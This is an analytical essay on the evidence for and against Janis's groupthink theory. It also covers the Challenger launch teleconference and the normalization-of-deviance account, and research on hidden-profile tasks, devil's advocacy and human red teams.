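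Ahlfinger and Esser's *Testing the groupthink model* (2001) varied the leader's behavior and the members' personalities. Groups whose leaders promoted their own solution showed more symptoms of groupthink, discussed fewer facts and decided faster. Filling a group with people predisposed to conform did not have the predicted effect.

Aldag and Fuller objected that the leadership result is true almost by definition, since a leader who discourages open discussion will hear fewer alternatives. This is a fair criticism of studies that only count options, but it applies less to the finding on private agreement. A forceful leader could have persuaded members, and in Leana's groups many apparently remained unpersuaded. The more serious gap is in the evidence on decision quality, which need not suffer from a shorter list of options if the best one stays on it. Flowers did not measure decision quality,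 and Turner and Pratkanis note that the early leadership experiments found no harm to performance.

Evidence on decision procedures is weaker. In 1984 Esser and Callaway asked groups to rank items saved from a burning ship by their value for survival, and compared the rankings with those of experts. Telling groups to consider every alternative made no difference in the planned analysis. Only afterward, when they reclassified the groups by how cohesive the members said they felt, did they find the result Janis would have expected: the most cohesive groups without such instructions had disagreed least and done worst. In a follow-up a year later, methodical procedures made groups slower without improving their decisions. Kameda and Sugimori found in 1993 that groups that had to reach unanimity made worse decisions than groups that could decide by majority.

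### Park's test and the question of stakes

Park (2000), in *A comprehensive empirical investigation of the relationships among variables*, tried to test the whole model. He had 64 groups of four students role-play a difficult decision for 50 minutes, and measured all 24 of the model's variables. Aldag reports that only two of the 23 predicted relationships were significant in the direction Janis's theory requires, while seven were significant in the opposite direction and 14 were not significant. At the conventional 5 per cent threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant result in 23 tests, so the two results in the predicted direction are weak support. The seven in the opposite direction are harder to attribute to chance. Park concluded that Janis's predictions were "only partially correct".

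Defenders of the theory reply that such experiments leave out important conditions. Park acknowledged that his groups' decisions had no real consequences and that groups formed for an experiment have little cohesion. Aldag and Fuller rejected the theory but accepted much of this criticism, pointing out that the laboratory studies had used only students, rather than generals, managers or politicians, and had left out the power struggles of real organizations. The laboratory studies that failed to support Janis are therefore weaker evidence against his theory than one would expect from their number.

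But this defence also narrows the theory. If groupthink requires severe stress, an established group and a strong shared identity, it does not apply to most of the committees people accuse of it. The results of a study of real teams are also hard to reconcile with the theory. Choi and Kim's *The organizational application of groupthink and its limitations in organizations* (1999) surveyed members of teams that had faced 30 crises at work. The symptoms of groupthink formed two clusters. Teams with more of the symptoms in one cluster performed better, but neither the other cluster nor defects in decision-making reliably predicted performance. The survey relied on members' own descriptions, and people on a successful team may remember its confidence and unity more readily.

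Measurement is a problem in the laboratory too. A commercial questionnaire, the Groupthink Index, has five items for each of the eight symptoms. When Richardson gave it to 284 people in 1994, answers to the items for a single symptom were only weakly related. Their reliability ranged from 0.02 to 0.46, while researchers usually want at least 0.7. Esser, who later found three factors in these data instead of eight, thought that the symptoms might not be distinct, or that the questionnaires might be at fault. One difficulty is that respondents have to describe the other members of their group, and nobody can observe a colleague's self-censorship.

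### Rival explanations

Aldag and Fuller concluded that no study had fully tested Janis's model and none had found results entirely consistent with it. They distinguished a strong interpretation, in which specified conditions produce symptoms that lead to defective decisions, from a weak one, in which some subset of these features is enough to count as groupthink. The evidence did not support the strong interpretation. The weak one is easier to satisfy, but it leaves unclear what is specific to groupthink. Confidence in a decision and pressure to agree occur in most groups, and can be useful when the majority is right. Aldag and Fuller thought that mindguards and self-censorship better distinguished groupthink from ordinary group behaviour.

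Esser defended a view closer to the weak interpretation by comparing groupthink to a syndrome, which an observer can recognize without finding every symptom. A group with no enemy, for instance, cannot stereotype one. The comparison is reasonable, but it departs from Janis's rule that practically all the symptoms must be present, and it leaves analysts to decide how many are enough.

According to Rose, the psychologist Robert Baron argued in 2005 that groupthink, by contrast, occurs in a far wider range of groups than Janis had envisaged, and that the evidence had largely failed to support the theory's more ambitious predictions. If ordinary groups regularly show the symptoms of groupthink, finding those symptoms after a disaster does little to explain it, because the same group might also have shown them when it succeeded.

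In 1989, Glen Whyte offered another explanation of the fiascoes Janis studied. It draws on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of decisions under risk, in which people who see only losses in their options tend to prefer a gamble to a certain loss. Whyte combined this with pressure for uniformity and group polarization, the tendency of discussion to push a group further in the direction its members already lean. Kennedy's advisers might have seen cancelling the Cuban invasion as a certain loss, since they would have had to disperse angry exiles and would have looked weak, and the landing as a chance to avoid that loss. Each adviser could have leaned towards the gamble before hearing the others. Their discussion would then have amplified a shared error instead of suppressing correct doubts.

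Roderick Kramer re-examined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions in 1998 using declassified documents. In Rose's summary, he found evidence of political motives, not necessarily of groupthink. Kramer argued that Kennedy and Johnson judged their options mainly by the possible political losses and damage to their reputations. This fits Kennedy's insistence on a less conspicuous landing site, which weakened the military plan to hide the American role. It does not explain why advisers with serious doubts said yes when Kennedy asked them. Deference can limit criticism of a plan even when a leader favours it for political reasons.

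Bertram Raven questioned in 1974 whether Nixon's men were a close group, but he still defended the theory of groupthink in 1998. His *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998) attributed both affairs to a "runaway norm", and Rose quotes his view that the theory's basic principles "still held strong".

### Groupthink as an official diagnosis

These disputes have had little effect on public use of the word. Commentators have blamed groupthink for the American invasion of Iraq. Boris Johnson's former chief adviser, Dominic Cummings, used the term 15 times in evidence to MPs about the British government's response to Covid-19. Aldag cites a reply in the *Guardian* by the social psychologists Stephen Reicher and John Drury, who argued that blaming groupthink obscured the real reasons for the bad decisions.

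Investigators who use "groupthink" loosely can end up applying it to any process that came before a bad outcome, which makes the diagnosis impossible to refute. Such a diagnosis also gives little guidance on what to change, because better-run meetings can bring out hidden doubts, but a group with a shared blind spot needs people with different knowledge.

### The parts that survived

The best-supported conditions concern how a group works more than how its members feel about one another. Janis helped test the last step in his theory, that defective decision-making leads to worse outcomes. With Gregory Herek and Paul Huth, he examined 19 international crises that American presidents faced between 1947 and 1973. Decisions with more of the seven defects tended to turn out worse for American interests and to increase international conflict. This suggests that careful procedure matters, but they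 did not test whether groupthink had caused the defects. Schafer and Crichlow's 2002 study of 33 international decisions, which Rose lists, also supported the importance of structural faults such as insulation and leaders who were not impartial.

The jury that tried the car maker John DeLorean for drug trafficking contrasts with the fiascoes. Neck and Moorhead found that it met five of Janis's conditions for groupthink but showed none of the symptoms. Only two conditions were missing, because the jury's leader did not push a verdict and the jury followed methodical procedures. Neck and Moorhead gave most of the credit to the procedures.

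Accountability, which was not in Janis's model, may also help. In 1991 Kroon, 't Hart and van Kreveld asked students to act as prison administrators after a riot. Groups whose members expected to answer for their decisions had more trouble agreeing, but they made better and less risky choices, especially when members were individually accountable. In a second experiment, accountability had similar effects on discussion among men but not among women.

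Similarity among members predicted groupthink in McCauley's historical cases, but none of the 11 laboratory studies that Esser reviewed compared groups whose members had similar backgrounds or ideologies with groups whose members differed. The experiments on leaders and procedures mostly measured whether groups used the facts and ideas their members already had. They did not test whether better leadership or procedures could help a group notice something that all its members had missed.

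## The Challenger launch decision and its explanations, 1986 to 2026

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, had advised NASA to wait for warmer weather, but their managers withdrew the advice after a private discussion. Several researchers have attributed the launch to groupthink, which would mean that people suppressed a warning. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued instead that engineers and managers had developed a mistaken belief together over several years, which would mean that most of them no longer recognized a warning.

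### Damage to the booster seals, 1977 to 1985

Each booster was a stack of four steel cases filled with fuel. Workers joined the cases at the launch site, and two rubber O-rings, a quarter of an inch thick and about 37 feet around, sealed each of these "field joints." When the motor ignited, gas pressure was supposed to push the primary O-ring into the gap between the cases. The secondary O-ring was a backup, and a layer of putty was meant to keep the hot gas away from both.

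The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), chaired by William Rogers, traced the booster joint problem back to a test in 1977. Thiokol had expected pressure to close the joint, but in the test it opened slightly, which could leave the secondary O-ring with nothing to press against. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called it unacceptable to leave the design unchanged. Memos he wrote for his branch chief in 1978 and 1979 repeated the objection, and one warned of catastrophic failure. Thiokol and Marshall still disagreed about how far the joint opened when Challenger flew. In 1982 Marshall formally stopped counting the secondary O-ring as a reliable backup, but several of its managers still believed it would work in all but the worst cases.

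Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into a primary ring. Thiokol blamed jets of gas passing through holes in the putty, and calculated that a jet could remove at most 0.090 inches. A laboratory test showed that a ring with 0.095 inches missing would still seal, so later reviews treated damage within the limit as acceptable. In 1984 the engineers raised the air pressure they used to check the joints for leaks. They knew this blew more holes in the putty and could cause more erosion, but they wanted to be sure the rings sealed.

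The January 1985 flight was the coldest so far, with the O-rings at 53°F (12°C). For the first time, gas got past a primary ring in a field joint, leaving soot that the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly described as jet black. Thiokol then compressed O-rings on a test bench and moved the metal away to see whether the rubber would follow. At 100°F the rubber kept contact, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

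In April 1985 a primary O-ring in a different joint, at the nozzle, never sealed and lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum. In response, Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager at Marshall, imposed a "launch constraint", which required reviewers to address the problem before each flight, but he then waived it every time. Boisjoly warned his superiors in July that the same failure in a field joint could kill a crew. In August, Thiokol and Marshall managers told NASA headquarters that the seals needed urgent work but that it was safe to keep flying.

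### The teleconference of 27 January 1986

On the afternoon before the launch, the Thiokol engineer Robert Ebeling heard that the temperature might fall to 18°F overnight and called his colleagues together. They raised their concerns with NASA by telephone at 5:45 p.m. Eastern time. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, thought Thiokol was recommending a delay, but his superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought it was only raising questions that needed looking into.

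More people joined a second call at 8:45 p.m. The commission listed 34 participants: 14 at Thiokol in Utah, 15 at Marshall in Alabama and five at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. Boisjoly explained that cold would harden the O-rings and slow their movement into the gap, like pushing a brick rather than a sponge into a crack. He said he could not quantify the danger when asked. Someone pointed out that soot had also passed a ring on a flight at 75°F, and Boisjoly answered that far more had passed on the 53°F flight. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, then gave the company's recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F.

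Mulloy turned to Joseph Kilminster, the Thiokol vice president in charge of the boosters, who supported the engineers. Mulloy replied that nothing in their data changed the reasoning behind earlier flights. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Mulloy also asked whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April. He later testified that he might have said something like that, but that only people at Kennedy seemed to have heard it. But Ebeling, who was in Utah, quoted the remark to a reporter three weeks after the accident, according to Michigan Public's *40 years after Challenger* (2026).

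At about 10:30 p.m. Kilminster asked for five minutes off the teleconference so that Thiokol could confer, but the break lasted thirty. Jerald Mason, the most senior executive in the room, said they had to make a management decision. The engineer Arnold Thompson sketched the joint on a notepad for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Each stopped when he saw that he was not persuading them. Boisjoly recalled that no other engineer spoke on either side of the argument. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the four managers then agreed to launch. They reasoned that the primary O-ring could survive three times the worst erosion yet seen, and that the secondary would seal if the primary failed.

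When the call resumed at 11 p.m., Kilminster read out the new recommendation. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, argued with Mulloy during the break and again after the call, but neither Mulloy nor Reinartz told the shuttle programme's manager, Arnold Aldrich, about the dispute. Aldrich testified that he had not known of Thiokol's objections, as did the launch director and two other senior officials. The O-rings were at about 31°F the next morning, 22 degrees colder than on any earlier flight, and a field joint near the bottom of the right-hand booster failed.

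### The case for groupthink

In 1989 Esser and Lindoerfer searched the commission's report for statements showing that Janis's conditions, symptoms or decision defects were present or absent. Of the 88 statements they scored, twice as many counted for groupthink as against it. In the 24 hours before launch, the balance moved further towards groupthink and stayed there.

Moorhead, Ference and Neck read the same report in 1991 and found three of Janis's conditions (cohesion, insulation and a leader who promotes a solution), all eight symptoms and five of the seven defects. They proposed giving time pressure and leadership style a larger role in the theory. Esser's 1995 case study found six conditions and all seven defects, but only five symptoms. The three missing symptoms were the illusion of invulnerability, the belief in the group's morality and the stereotyping of opponents. Both studies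 concluded that groupthink had occurred, but Janis required practically all of the symptoms to be present, and it is doubtful that Esser's five were enough.

Some of the testimony closely matches symptoms of groupthink. Hardy's remark and Mason's instruction to Lund put pressure on people who opposed the launch. Reinartz took the silence on the line for consent, and William Lucas, Marshall's director, testified that Reinartz had told him Thiokol and Marshall were unanimous. Mulloy and Reinartz kept the dispute from Aldrich, as Janis's mindguards would, although Mulloy insisted that it was a matter for his level of management and that they had resolved it.

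Counting statements is weaker evidence than it looks, because the commission's report focuses on what went wrong and nobody has coded the discussions before a successful launch in the same way. Hardy testified that the call was much like many earlier ones about flight readiness. If the same blunt challenges also came before safe flights, they would not explain the accident.

Dissent is a larger difficulty for the groupthink explanation. Thiokol's engineers asked for the discussion, and Lund and Kilminster opposed the launch in front of their customer. Boisjoly and Thompson kept objecting after their superiors began to waver. The participants also worked for two organizations at three sites, so it is hard to see them as one close-knit group protecting its unity.

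The commission gave a more commercial explanation, concluding that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves at Marshall's urging "to accommodate a major customer". Michigan Public reports that the contract was worth $800 million, was up for renewal that year, and carried a $10 million penalty if the boosters delayed a launch. Giving way to a customer for fear of losing a contract is closer to the calculated caution that Janis contrasted with groupthink. Among the managers, Mason said that Marshall's remarks had made little difference to him. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *40 years later, a new look at lessons from the Challenger disaster*, a republished Washington Post article, reports that Kilminster, aged 91, acknowledged pressure from NASA in an interview with the Post but would not say that it had changed his mind.

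Lund gave another reason for changing his mind. He testified that before earlier flights, Thiokol had always had to convince Marshall that its boosters were ready, but that night the company had tried to prove that they would fail, and could not. He did not notice the switch until several days later. The next morning, Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told NASA that it could not assure a safe launch because of ice on the launch pad. NASA's managers did not take this as a recommendation to stop, and a Rockwell vice president admitted that he had never used the words "no-go". The commission found Rockwell's advice ambiguous, but also criticized NASA for apparently expecting a contractor to prove that a launch was unsafe. Requiring proof for objections can lead a group to the wrong decision even if it hears all of them.

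### Vaughan and the normalization of deviance

According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, the commission held that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were dangerous. Vaughan began with a similar suspicion. She told Columbia Magazine, in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, that she had been looking for an organization that broke its own rules, and NASA seemed to be one. Documents in the National Archives changed her mind, and her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, called the accident a mistake rather than misconduct.

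In *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, Vaughan (1997) summarized her explanation, the normalization of deviance. Engineers and managers repeatedly found that the joint did not behave as designed. At first they treated this as a possible danger. Then they analysed it, concluded that the shuttle could fly safely, and officially reclassified the result as acceptable. Each acceptance became a precedent for the next. Vaughan considered the first acceptance critical, because the engineers had expected no damage but accepted it when they found some. The Thiokol engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had themselves recommended earlier flights during this period.

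She explained why the warnings looked less alarming at the time by sorting them into three kinds:

- Mixed signals were signs of danger followed by signs that all was well. Engineers found damage, corrected what they took to be the cause, and then saw several flights return without any.
- Weak signals were hard to interpret or seemed unlikely to recur. After the cold flight of January 1985, the engineers thought that Florida would not soon have another such run of freezing nights.
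- Routine signals came so often that they lost their force. By mid-1985 O-ring erosion was occurring on every flight, and because the engineers had predicted it, they took it as proof that they understood the joint.

The organization reinforced this way of thinking. NASA had promised Congress frequent flights, so everyone knew without being told that the schedule mattered. In keeping with the agency's engineering tradition, managers deciding whether to launch expected numbers and gave little weight to intuition. Staff also believed that following every procedure made a flight as safe as it could be. Vaughan described this as conformity, by which she meant obeying the organization's rules and standards rather than yielding to colleagues as Asch's subjects did.

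Vaughan thought these standards worked against the engineers on the night of the teleconference. They had set themselves a deadline that would let NASA avoid the cost of filling and then draining the fuel tank. In the rush they divided up the charts, and some people wrote the final recommendation without seeing all the data. The Marshall managers then attacked weak points in the analysis, as they normally did. Vaughan thought an engineer's hunch should have been enough to stop a launch, even if it could never justify one.

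She also argued that if managers had known the launch was unsafe, they could have waited until the afternoon, when forecasters expected 40 to 50°F. Their decision not to wait suggests that they did not believe they were gambling with the crew's lives. But the afternoon would still have been below Thiokol's limit of 53°F, so waiting would not have easily satisfied both the engineers and the schedule.

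### Doubts that normalization does not explain

Fewer people believed the risk was acceptable than Vaughan's summary implies. Ray had rejected the joint before the shuttle first flew, and by late 1985 Ebeling was telling colleagues on Thiokol's seal team that the company should ship no more motors until it had fixed the problem. When the commission asked whether he had voiced this concern, he replied, "Unfortunately, not to the right people." Thiokol's bench tests had also strengthened the evidence about cold within months of the January 1985 flight. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Boisjoly later said that management had made him soften his conclusions about the cold.

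One episode from December 1985 looks more like deference than belief. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer helping to redesign the seals, wrote a letter asking for the O-ring problem to be closed in the tracking system at NASA's Marshall center, although nobody had solved it. When the commission asked why, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before the launch, the system listed the problem as closed, and the launch constraint did not come up in Challenger's readiness review. Mulloy called the entry an error.

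Vaughan's statement that managers followed every launch rule also needs qualifying. The commission found that NASA's problem-reporting rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, and that officials at that level apparently never learned of this one. Vaughan was writing about the rules for launch decisions, so her statement and the commission's finding may both be true, but the reporting procedures did not work as written.

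### What the temperature record showed

The best argument against the engineers was that gas had passed the O-rings on a flight at 75°F, so cold might not be the cause. The commission found that managers had compared the temperatures only of flights with damaged rings, which showed no obvious pattern. The pattern appears when the undamaged flights are included. The first row below gives the commission's figures, and the second comes from its table of individual flights.

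| Flights with field-joint damage | Joint at 63°F or below | Joint at 66°F or above |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 earlier flights | 4 of 4 | 3 of 20 |
| The 15 flights after the leak-check pressure rose | 4 of 4 | 2 of 11 |

The second row matters because all four cold flights took place after engineers had raised the leak-check pressure, which was also a suspected cause of damage. Cold flights still did much worse than warm ones at the same pressure. This evidence was considerably stronger than the engineers made it sound, though it was not conclusive, since four flights are very few and O-rings in the nozzle joints had eroded on seven of the warmer flights.

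Vaughan puts more of the blame on the engineers' charts. The engineers asked for a minimum launch temperature of 53°F, yet included data suggesting that the O-rings would hold at 30°F, and some of the charts had earlier supported recommendations to fly. Her criticism is fair, although the reassuring data were weak too. Mulloy told the commission that the O-rings had worked in two tests at 30°F, but conceded that neither test had used an actual joint.

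Boisjoly also argued from the damaged flights, comparing the soot from the coldest with the soot from a warm one. He and the managers drew opposite conclusions, but both made the mistake of leaving out the undamaged flights. More candour would not have corrected that, because somebody had to think of counting those flights.

### Who still disagreed at eleven o'clock

Vaughan writes that some engineers favoured the launch and that the commission called only opponents to testify. She adds that all but two of the engineers agreed that the engineering analysis was flawed and unlikely to persuade the managers. Russell, however, told the Washington Post that the team was "unified" when it went into the meeting, and the Post's article in The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that every engineer in the Utah conference room opposed launching.

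The 1986 testimony partly supports each of them. Boisjoly said that, as far as he knew, Thiokol's first recommendation was unanimous, and that no engineer in the room ever spoke in favour of launching, but he also said some had since told people they would support the decision. Of the seven Thiokol witnesses the commission lists for its hearings on 14 and 25 February, three were executives who had approved the launch and four (Boisjoly, Thompson, McDonald and Russell) had opposed it, which fits Vaughan's complaint about who testified. Some of the engineers she had in mind may have worked at Marshall, where Hardy said none of his main advisers disagreed with him. Others may have backed Thiokol's recommendation at nine o'clock and felt less sure by eleven. Nobody counted the engineers' opinions at the time, and Boisjoly testified that the managers never polled him.

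Russell is clearer about his own silence. He told the Post that he must have felt intimidated, and that once the managers had decided, "I would not dare to refute it." He told NPR, in a report that Michigan Public carried, that he wished he had said there was a dissenting view. Forty years of regret may have sharpened this memory, but it matches the record of what happened when Reinartz asked for objections. His silence is hard to explain by a shared belief that the risk was acceptable, because he did not hold that belief that night.

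Boisjoly kept quiet at the same moment for a different reason. He testified that he had already done all he could, and that managers had the right to weigh an engineer's advice and then decide. He was deferring to their authority. He had not changed his mind or hidden his view from his superiors, but the people listening in Alabama and Florida could not tell his silence from Russell's.

Vaughan reports that during the break, people at the other two sites expected Thiokol to hold firm, and the top decision-maker at Marshall was listing the people he would have to call to stop the launch. The engineers in Utah needed to know about this support but did not. Lucas later said that he would have objected if he had known how many Thiokol engineers opposed the flight. That was easy to say after the accident, but Hardy had told Thiokol during the call that he would not launch against its advice.

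### Columbia, 2003

After Challenger, NASA changed its launch procedures so that contractors' objections would reach the officials in charge, and set up an anonymous reporting system. In 1997 Vaughan wrote that the official response had focused on the technology, the individuals and the decision rules, and left many of the organizational causes untouched.

Six years later, a piece of foam insulation broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle Columbia during launch and struck its left wing. The damaged shuttle broke apart on its return to Earth, killing its crew of seven. The investigators partly blamed organizational barriers that blocked safety information and "stifled professional differences of opinion", as Michigan Public quotes their report. According to Columbia Magazine, the report echoed the findings on Challenger. Vaughan recalls a woman saying "I can't believe we did this again" in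 tears at a NASA lunch.

This is good evidence that NASA still had trouble getting doubts to decision-makers, despite rules designed for that purpose. It is weaker evidence about normalization, because managers can stifle disagreement only if somebody disagrees. The diagnosis was also not entirely independent of Vaughan's, since her book had been out for seven years and the magazine reports that she was invited to join the investigation board. Russell evidently thinks the problem could return. In 2025 he toured NASA centres to talk about Challenger while the agency prepared Artemis II, a crewed flight past the Moon.

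### Which failure occurred at which stage

Engineers argued openly about the joint between 1977 and 1980, so neither silence nor a common blind spot explains why NASA kept the design. Those who objected lacked the authority to change it. Vaughan's account best explains the period after the shuttle began flying. From 1981 to early 1985, most of the people responsible for the boosters seem to have sincerely believed that the joint damage was tolerable. Each review built on the one before, whereas Knight and Leveson's programmers made their errors while working independently, but the practical effect was similar. A secret vote before a 1984 flight would probably have approved the launch. Only a different kind of test or an outsider with no stake in the earlier decisions was likely to change the result.

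During 1985 doubts grew faster in private than in official communications, and at the end of the year Russell signed a letter that he could justify only by saying that someone had asked for it. On 27 January the engineers overcame this reluctance to express doubt officially and at first persuaded their company to oppose a launch. They lost the argument partly because both sides misread the temperature record and partly because Marshall asked for proof that nobody could have supplied.

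Social conformity was most clearly harmful in the last few minutes of the call. Reinartz's question resembled the second-chance meeting that Janis recommended, but he put it to 34 people on an open line, just after Thiokol's managers had announced their decision. A Thiokol engineer who objected would have had to contradict his employer in front of its customer. With a written vote by the engineers at all three sites, NASA would have learned what Russell did not dare to say.

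## Whether dissent can be arranged, 1985 to 2026

A written vote before the Challenger launch would have collected doubts that engineers already had. Groups can also go wrong when no member has a doubt but each holds part of the evidence that would raise one. Psychologists study this problem with hidden-profile tasks, in which members can identify the best option only by pooling facts that each holds alone. Experimenters use these tasks to test whether disagreement helps, because they know which option is best and who has which facts.

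### Facts that stay with one member

*Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) illustrates the problem with eleven equally convincing facts, seven favouring option A and four favouring option B. Suppose the options are two candidates for a job, and a committee of three holds the facts as follows.

| Member | Facts favouring A | Facts favouring B | Preference |
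|---|---|---|---|
| X | a1, a2, a3 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B, by 4 to 3 |
| Y | a1, a4, a5 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B, by 4 to 3 |
| Z | a1, a6, a7 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B, by 4 to 3 |
| All three together | a1 to a7 | b1 to b4 | A, by 7 to 4 |

In a secret first vote, every member would sincerely choose B. By that test, the committee seems to have a shared blind spot, but it does not need an outsider because its members already have all the facts between them.

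Two things keep those facts from coming out. First, a fact is more likely to come up when more members know it. If each member has a 40 per cent chance of mentioning any fact he or she knows, a fact known only to X has a 40 per cent chance of coming up, while a fact known to all three has about a 78 per cent chance (1 − 0.6³). Second, members tend to bring up facts that support the candidate they already prefer, and here those are the facts about B that everyone has read.

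Stasser and Titus asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and the others had four each. When every member read everything, 83 per cent of groups chose A. When each member saw only two of A's good points but all of his bad ones, seven of 38 groups (18 per cent) chose him, although the students knew that their colleagues might have different information. All seven groups included at least two members who had favoured A from the start. In the groups given facts that favoured B, support for B rose from 61 to 75 per cent during the discussion.

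Lu, Yuan and McLeod's 2012 meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies found that groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had full information. Groups also mentioned more common facts than unique ones, by about two standard deviations, a very large gap for such research. Decision quality depended more on how many of the available unique facts a group mentioned than on the share of the discussion those facts took up. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011), in *Process gains in group decision making*, similarly concluded that groups fail because they pool too little information, not because they favour what everyone knows.

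Even a group that shares all its information may not choose the best option. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people partial information, then a record of a discussion that included every fact. Hardly any of them found the best option. People tend to accept facts that support their preference and examine other facts more critically, so a member who already prefers option B can hear all seven arguments for option A and discount most of them.

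### Disagreement that members bring with them

Stasser and Titus expected disagreement to bring out the case for A, so in some groups they gave two members facts that favoured B and the other two facts that favoured C. Twelve per cent of these groups chose A, compared with 24 per cent of the groups in which all four members' facts favoured B, a difference that was not statistically significant.

In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues thought the 1985 test had probably failed because people do not always prefer the option their facts favour. They cited a calculation that at most 15 of the 57 groups had the mix of opinions the design called for. In their own experiment, they asked students for their private choices first and then used those choices to form the groups.

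The students acted as an airline committee choosing one of four pilots. The best pilot had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. In the hidden-profile groups, each student saw three good and three bad points for the best pilot, but four good and two bad for each of the others.

| Private choices before the discussion | Three-person groups | Chose the best pilot |
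|---|---|---|
| All members preferred the same wrong pilot | 28 | 7% |
| Members disagreed, and all were wrong | 46 | 26% |
| Members disagreed, and one was right | 42 | 62% |
| Every member had all the facts | 19 | 100% |

The second row matters most because these groups had no correct member to follow. Disagreement made them discuss the options for longer, and in doing so they found the case for a pilot none of them had wanted. Groups with any disagreement talked for about 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71 per cent of the facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54 per cent for unanimous groups. In one unanimous group, the members named their preferred pilot, found that they agreed, and stopped without exchanging any facts. A single dissenter improved decisions as much as a three-way split did.

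The rise from 7 to 26 per cent is less secure than the rest of the table. It depends on 14 successful groups and is only just statistically significant, and the experimenters could not assign students to groups entirely at random. Nearly three-quarters of the groups that disagreed without a correct member still chose the wrong pilot. The students also knew that one pilot was clearly best, which real boards seldom know about their options. That knowledge may have helped them. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, an earlier study that used a murder mystery, started from the idea that groups overlook fewer unshared facts when they believe a problem has a demonstrable answer.

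### Critics by appointment

A leader whose advisers all agree can follow Janis's advice and appoint a devil's advocate. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) reports that the Catholic Church created the original post in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood, and abolished it in 1983. In the same article, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth argues that an appointed critic cannot replace authentic dissent, which comes from someone who believes the objection.

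She bases this on two experiments. In the first, four people sat behind partitions and decided by computer how much compensation an injured person should get. Everyone favoured a low award. The experimenters had written all the messages that participants saw, and in some sessions one supposed member argued for a high award. The arguments were always the same, but some participants were told that the member believed them and others that the experimenter had asked the member to make them. When participants then listed their thoughts about the case, those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for their original view.

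In the second experiment of *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) counted and rated the solutions people proposed to a management problem. They compared a sincere dissenter with three devil's advocates: one whose opinion was unknown, one known to disagree with her assigned argument, and one known to believe it. Only the sincere dissenter led people to propose more solutions, and more creative ones. The devil's advocate known to believe her argument used the same script as the sincere dissenter, yet the experimenter's request that she play the role was enough to remove the benefit. Nemeth's explanation is that people treat a role-player differently because they cannot persuade her to change her mind.

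Neither experiment measured whether a group decided well. A person can list balanced thoughts and then choose badly, and Schulz-Hardt and colleagues question whether more creative solutions are necessarily better. They also doubt that reading a dissenter's messages has the same effect as arguing with a dissenter in a meeting.

Appointed critics fare better in studies that did measure decisions. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis covered devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry, in which the critic also proposes a rival plan. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, summarize past research as showing that both techniques improved group performance compared with unchallenged expert advice. This is compatible with Nemeth's results, because she compared appointed critics with sincere ones rather than with no critic.

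In *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) point out that earlier experiments typically gave every member the same information, so an appointed critic may only have made each person think harder about facts they already had. They gave 28 groups of three a series of hidden profiles to test whether the technique also helps members pool different facts. In half the groups, each member argued for one option for three minutes, then switched to another, until everyone had argued for all three.

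These groups mentioned 44 per cent of the facts that only one member knew, compared with 38 per cent in free discussion, but their decisions were not reliably better. Groups of both types solved only 7 per cent of the hidden profiles. In 74 of the 81 cases with a clear majority before discussion, the group chose the option that majority had favoured. With so few groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

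A later experiment, *Uncovering hidden profiles*, did find that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups in free discussion, but they also had more emotional conflict, which might make a decision harder to carry out. The benefit may also be smaller when the facts are more strongly misleading. An appointed critic is probably better than none, but the evidence is weakest for the groups that most need one, those in which each member's own facts favor the wrong choice.

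### Red teams

A red team attacks a plan, system or assessment. In intelligence work it may use the main analysts' evidence to build the best case for another conclusion, or plan as the enemy would. Israeli military intelligence set up an office for contrary assessments after it failed to foresee the 1973 war, and the CIA created its "Red Cell" just after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

The evidence on intelligence red teams comes mostly from individual cases, which have the same weakness as Janis's. In 1976 the CIA gave a panel of outsiders, known as Team B, access to secret material on the Soviet Union and asked for a competing estimate. The organizers chose people who were already more suspicious of Soviet intentions than the agency was. The panel's disagreement was sincere, but several of its claims about Soviet weapons later proved exaggerated. Nemeth would reply that a sincere dissenter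 improves other people's thinking even when wrong. That may be true, but whoever chooses a red team's members can largely determine its conclusion.

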